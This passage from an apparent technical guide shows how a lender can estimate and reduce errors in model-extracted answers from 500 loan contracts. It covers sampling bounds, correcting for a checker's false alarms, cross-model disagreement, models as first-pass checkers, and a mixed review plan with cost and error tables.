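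| 100 | 3% | 4% | 400 |
| 300 | 1% | 1.3% | 133 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.4% | 40 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.13% | 13 |

Even when a random sample contains no errors, a very large pool can still contain many. Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *GHOSTCITE*, used software to look up 2.2 million citations from papers at computer science conferences. It flagged 2,530, and people confirmed that 739 of these were invalid. The researchers also checked 400 random citations that the software had passed and found none invalid. By the rule of three, up to 0.75% of the passed citations could still be invalid, which would be about 16,000. The sample therefore shows that invalid citations are rare among those the software passed, but not that the software caught most of the invalid ones.

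### Correcting for the checker's mistakes

Checkers also flag correct answers, so the share they flag is not the error rate. If *p* is the true error rate, they flag *p* × catch rate of the answers correctly and (1 − *p*) × false alarm rate wrongly. Solving for *p* gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which comes from epidemiology:

true error rate = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (catch rate − false alarm rate)

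Suppose a checker flags 75% of wrong answers and 10% of correct ones. If the checker reads 400 random answers and flags 53, or 13.25%, the corrected error rate is (0.1325 − 0.10) / (0.75 − 0.10), or 5%.

The correction magnifies uncertainty. The Wilson interval for the share flagged runs from 10.3% to 16.9%, which corrects to a true error rate between 0.4% and 10.7%. The corrected estimate is also sensitive to the false alarm rate. If that rate were 12%, the same 53 flags would imply an error rate of only 2%.

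Adjudicating the flags solves much of this problem. If the adjudicator confirms 15 of the 53 as real errors, no false alarms remain, and the lender only has to divide the confirmed error rate by the catch rate. The confirmed rate is 15/400, or 3.75%, and dividing it by 0.75 gives an estimated error rate of 5%. The interval narrows to between 3.0% and 8.1%. At three minutes per flag, the adjudication takes less than three hours. The catch rate is also an estimate, but its uncertainty matters less. The range in the earlier example with 100 planted errors was 66% to 82%, and using those two values would give error rates of 5.7% and 4.6%.

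### Clustered errors need a larger sample

The rule of three assumes that each answer is drawn independently. Checking all 20 answers in each of 15 contracts violates this assumption, because errors tend to cluster within contracts. The checker opens only 15 documents but may miss the few bad contracts.

The adjustment is the same as for auditing a graph. With a correlation of 0.1 between answers from the same contract, 300 answers from 15 contracts carry about as much information as 103 independent ones. A clean result then gives an upper bound of 2.9% instead of 1%. To get back to 1%, the lender has to check more answers, though not necessarily for more hours:

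| Answers checked per contract | Answers needed | Contracts to open | Hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 300 | 300 | 29 |
| 5 | 420 | 84 | 12 |
| 20 | 880 | 44 | 15 |

These times assume 45 seconds per answer and five minutes to open each contract. The correlation is invented, so a lender should estimate it from its own first results.

### A sample check in equity research

In *Generative AI for Analysts*, Xue, Zhang and Zhu (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to extract the sources, topics and methods of analysis from stock analysts' reports. They drew 200 random segments of text and asked two undergraduates familiar with such reports to check the output independently. The model gave no response for two segments, leaving 198. A segment passed only if the student found nothing incorrect or missing.

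| | Student 2 passed it | Student 2 flagged it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Student 1 passed it | 145 | 12 |
| Student 1 flagged it | 37 | 4 |

Xue and colleagues counted a segment as correct only if both students passed it. By that standard, 145 of 198 segments (73%) were correct, with a Wilson interval of 67% to 79%.

The two students flagged 53 segments between them but agreed on only 4, about as many as chance would produce (Cohen's kappa 0.03). The published totals for individual items also imply that they reported the same kind of problem in the same segment only once. They seem to have been looking for different things, since Student 1 marked 45 topics as incorrect and 7 as missing, while Student 2 marked 3 as incorrect and 17 as missing.

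According to Xue and colleagues, most disagreements involved ambiguous cases. For example, the model had classified "COVID impact" as a topic about the company, and Student 1 thought it belonged under the wider economy. If so, many of the flags aren't clear errors, and 73% is too low. But the students may also have missed real errors. If every flag had been right and each student had noticed errors independently, an overlap of only 4 would imply about 164 wrong segments (41 × 16 / 4). That total is hard to believe, but the small overlap means 53 is not a safe upper limit. The researchers would have learned much more by having a third person rule on the 53 segments than by checking another hundred.

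The sample was also too small to compare groups. Accuracy was 70.6% for reports from 2023 and 77.8% for those from 2024, not a significant difference. Xue and colleagues take this as a sign that accuracy did not drift, but the data are compatible with anything from a fall of 5 points to a rise of 20. A lender that wants separate error rates for old and new contracts needs a full-sized sample of each.

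### Choosing answers by stakes, type and conflict with the graph

To remove errors without reading every answer, the lender needs triage, which sends people only the answers that are most likely to be wrong or would do the most harm if wrong. Clinical trials have moved towards triage. Monitors traditionally compared the entries in a trial's database with patients' original records, which is called source data verification. Under risk-based monitoring, they concentrate on data that affect patients' safety or the main result, and on hospitals whose data look unusual.

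Zhang and Fu (2026), in *Ensuring trustworthy AI assisted guideline development for clinical practice*, recommend that people using a system that drafts medical guidelines verify the main outcomes of the most influential trials and a sample of borderline decisions about which studies to include, because reviewing everything again would cancel the time the system saves. They did not test the proposal.

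The simplest way to choose which answers to check is by how much work an error would cause. The average time a check saves is the chance that the answer is wrong, times the share of errors the check catches, times the work a missed error causes. Suppose a check takes 45 seconds and catches 75% of errors. If 4% of the answers about guarantors are wrong and a missed error causes ten hours of work, each check saves 18 minutes on average (0.04 × 0.75 × 600 minutes). If 4% of the street addresses are wrong too, but a missed error causes only ten minutes of work, each check saves 18 seconds on average and isn't worth doing.

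Reviewers can also use the type of answer to decide what to check. In *What Level of Automation is "Good Enough"?*, Li, Mathrani and Susnjak (2025) tested three models on 58 medical trials and proposed three levels of review. They would accept basic facts, such as a study's location, automatically unless the model's reported confidence was low. People would have to interpret unclear judgements about a study's quality and verify all the main statistical results.

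The lowest level works because those facts are both easy to extract and unimportant. When a fact is easy to extract but expensive to get wrong, such as a loan's maturity date, the lender should decide how closely to check it by the stakes. Relying on the model's confidence is also risky. In the same tests, 87.8% of the errors were missing values, and a model that overlooks a second guarantor may still report high confidence in its answer. The models were Gemini 2.0 Flash, Grok-3 and GPT-4o-mini, so the share may be different now.

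A conflict between the answer and the reference graph is a stronger signal where the graph has a triple, but checking for conflicts misses any mistake that the two share. The lender needs another signal for questions that the graph doesn't cover.

### Choosing answers by disagreement between models

A second model can cheaply indicate which answers to check. Both models answer every question, and people check only the answers on which the models disagree. *Collaborative Large Language Models for Automated Data Extraction in Living Systematic Reviews* (Khan, Ayub and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of this method with GPT-4-turbo and Claude 3 Opus on 17 publications about clinical trials, with 23 questions per publication.

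GPT-4-turbo and Claude agreed on 342 of the 391 answers (87%), and 94% of those answers were right. On the 49 disagreements, GPT-4-turbo was right 41% of the time and Claude 50%. Disagreement was therefore a useful warning, but checking only the disagreements would have missed about 20 wrong answers that the models agreed on, nearly half of Claude's roughly 45 errors. Correcting all of Claude's errors in the disagreements would have cut its error rate from about 11.5% to 5.2%.

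Khan and colleagues also showed each model the other's answer when the two disagreed. The models then agreed in 25 of the 49 cases, and accuracy rose to 76%. If that figure applies to those 25 answers, about 6 were still wrong, and a lender that didn't check those answers by hand would miss these errors too.

Those models are long out of date, but two newer ones had the same weakness. Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues (2026), in *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews using GPT‐5.2 and Google Gemini Pro*, gave them eight studies of repeat knee surgery in young people and asked 48 questions about each study.

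| | GPT-4-turbo and Claude 3 Opus | GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answers | 391 | 384 |
| Models agreed | 342 (87%) | 342 (89%) |
| Agreed but not fully right | About 20 (6%) | At least 27 (8%) |

The newer models may not be any worse, because Vivekanantha and colleagues marked strictly. They counted an answer as only partly correct if it gave the right average but left out the range. Most errors were omissions of minor details. In another 15 cases both models were wrong, which the researchers did not count as agreements. If the models gave the same wrong answer in all 15, about 12% of the matching answers were incomplete or wrong.

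The paper's main result is that at least one model was fully correct in 95.1% of cases, but its detailed counts add up to only 339 of 384, or 88.3%. Running both models cost $3.22, so almost all the expense is in the human review.

How much people must review depends on how the lender compares the answers. In *From API to Action* (Young, Fonseca and Poston, 2026), four models extracted details of brain stimulation from 67 trial records. Pairs of models agreed on only 48.6% of the answers about which part of the brain was stimulated when the wording had to be identical, but on 97.0% when only the meaning had to match. The second figure is close to the 95.5% accuracy against experts' answers. A lender that compared exact wording would send people thousands of pairs that mean the same thing, such as "English law" and "the laws of England".

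Young and colleagues also point out that agreement can't reveal an error that every model makes. Adding a third or fourth model helps only if it makes different mistakes. If all the models read the same file without the 2027 amendment to Loan 12, they will probably all give the old maturity date.

### Models as first-pass checkers

A model can also look for errors in existing answers, so that people only have to confirm what it finds. The test closest to the lender's task, *Automatic Detection of Data Entry Errors* from Amazon Web Services (Lepoint, Mansur and colleagues, 2025), used 50 expired vendor agreements and the records people had made of their terms. Its system, DocuBot, turns each record into a yes-or-no question, such as whether the agreement runs from one given date to another, and gives a model the question and the agreement's text.

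The researchers tested 168 correct records and 168 versions in which they had changed a date or an amount. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, answered each question three times, and the researchers used the majority answer. It caught 167 of the 168 errors and raised no false alarms. By the rule of three, its false alarm rate could be as high as 1.8%, but even that would mean only about 170 false alarms in the running example.

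This result depended on prompts that contained worked examples with step-by-step reasoning. Without the reasoning, the model caught only 61% of the errors, and 28% of those in purchase commitments, the most difficult type. Every planted error was also a wrong value. Asking about a recorded value can't reveal an omission, such as a second guarantor that someone forgot to record.

Checking records seems to be easier for a model than extracting them. When Lepoint and colleagues had the same model extract the records, it got only 120 of the 168 right.

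False alarms are a much bigger problem when the model lacks the source. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested models on scientific references, some real and some with invented or altered details. The models in this table had to judge from memory. The last column assumes that 2% of references are false, which Kim and colleagues consider realistic for conference submissions.

| Model | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Share of flags that are real |
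| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 5% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91% | 15% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92% | 16% | 10% |
| GPT-5.4 | 77% | 23% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91% | 70% | 3% |

Even with the best of these models, at least five flags in six would be false. Kim and colleagues conclude that whether a conference can use such a tool depends on its false alarm rate, since every flag is an accusation against a named author that a person has to investigate.

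The lender's case is different because it would otherwise have to read all 10,000 answers. Suppose 5% of them are wrong and a model with Opus 4.7's rates screens them first. It flags 453 of the wrong answers and 1,463 of the correct ones. A person who checks only those 1,916 answers and catches 75% of the errors will find 340. This takes a fifth of the reading and leaves 160 errors, compared with 125 after a full check. Errors also make up 24% of what the person reads instead of 5%, which may help them stay alert.

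The rates may change, though. Kim and colleagues tested Opus 4.7 on the same references in May and September 2026, and its false alarm rate rose from 7% to 15%. In a separate test, changing only the prompt's wording shifted models' false alarm rates by 10 to 37 percentage points. A lender would have to measure the rates on its own contracts and measure them again from time to time.

When Sonnet 4.6 could call a program that looks up references in databases, it caught 99% of the false references but also flagged 43% of the real ones. Models with such tools tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no record of it, which is the same mistake as treating a missing triple as proof that an answer is false. When the program checked every reference first and the model reviewed only the unclear cases, together they still caught 99% of the false references but flagged only 4% of the real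 ones. Kim and colleagues developed the program alongside the test, so they regard this result as an upper limit on performance.

Xu and colleagues got far worse results from 13 models released between December 2024 and September 2025. They gave each model 100 references, half of them invalid, and allowed it to search online. The models judged 38% correctly on average, while guessing would score about 50%. Only Baidu's ERNIE scored above 50%, reaching 56% by rejecting 94 of the 100 references. An average so far below chance suggests that something in the set-up pushed the models towards wrong answers. The references also came from published papers, so authors and reviewers had already missed the invalid ones, which may have been unusually hard to spot. The researchers' own software flagged 2,530 citations, and sixteen people needed about a month to check them all. Of these, 71% were false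 alarms, because the citation was valid or referred to something other than a paper.

Models can find errors that people have overlooked. Knauer, Greß and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance*, had two models audit 28 recently updated German-language cancer guidelines that experts had already reviewed. Gemini 2.5 Pro listed suspected errors, OpenAI's o4-mini-high filtered the list, and people checked the suspected errors that remained on it. They confirmed a median of 16.5 language errors per guideline, as well as errors in content. One of the content errors, in the formula for a leukaemia risk score, could have led a doctor to classify a high-risk patient as low-risk.

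The models cost less than 50 cents per guideline, and people needed 10 to 15 minutes to verify the flags. Nobody searched the guidelines again in full, so the share of errors the models missed is unknown. The results are good evidence for adding a model to a human check, but they don't show that a model could replace that check.

### A mixed plan for the 500 contracts

The lender can combine these methods. Suppose it treats 5 of its 20 questions as critical, such as those about the maturity date, the guarantors and the right to extend. People check all 2,500 answers to these and do the reverse pass for omissions. A second model also answers the other 15 questions, and people check every answer on which the two models differ. They also check 400 answers chosen at random from those on which the models agree.

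As before, 5% of answers are wrong and checkers catch 75% of the errors they see. Suppose the second model disagrees with 55% of the wrong answers and 7% of the correct ones, roughly as GPT-4-turbo did with Claude's answers.

| Group | Answers | Answers people check | Wrong before | Wrong after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Critical questions | 2,500 | 2,500 | 125 | 31 |
| Other questions, models disagree | 705 | 705 | 206 | 52 |
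| Other questions, models agree | 6,795 | 400 | 169 | 161 |
| Total | 10,000 | 3,605 | 500 | 244 |

The plan takes about 116 hours: 45 to check answers, 42 to open the contracts and 29 to adjudicate flags. A full check takes 233 hours and leaves 125 errors, so the plan halves the work and roughly doubles the errors left, but all the extra errors are in answers the lender considers less important. Opening the contracts now takes over a third of the time, because the critical questions require someone to open all 500.

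Where the graph covers one of the other 15 questions, people should also check the answers that conflict with the graph. They should receive the flagged answers and the random sample mixed, without labels, because a checker who knows that two models agreed on an answer may pass it too easily.

The random sample is the lender's only evidence about the 6,395 answers that nobody reads. Suppose an adjudicator confirms 8 errors among the 400 sampled answers, or 2%. Dividing that by the catch rate gives an estimated error rate of about 2.7%, with an interval from 1.4% to 5.2%, or about 90 to 350 wrong answers in the whole group. If the lender had set a 3% limit before it started, it could not yet claim to have met that limit, because the interval extends above 3%.

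It could enlarge the sample, but it should first see which questions the 8 errors concern. If 6 of them concern governing law, people can check the remaining governing-law answers in less than six hours, since they are opening every contract anyway.
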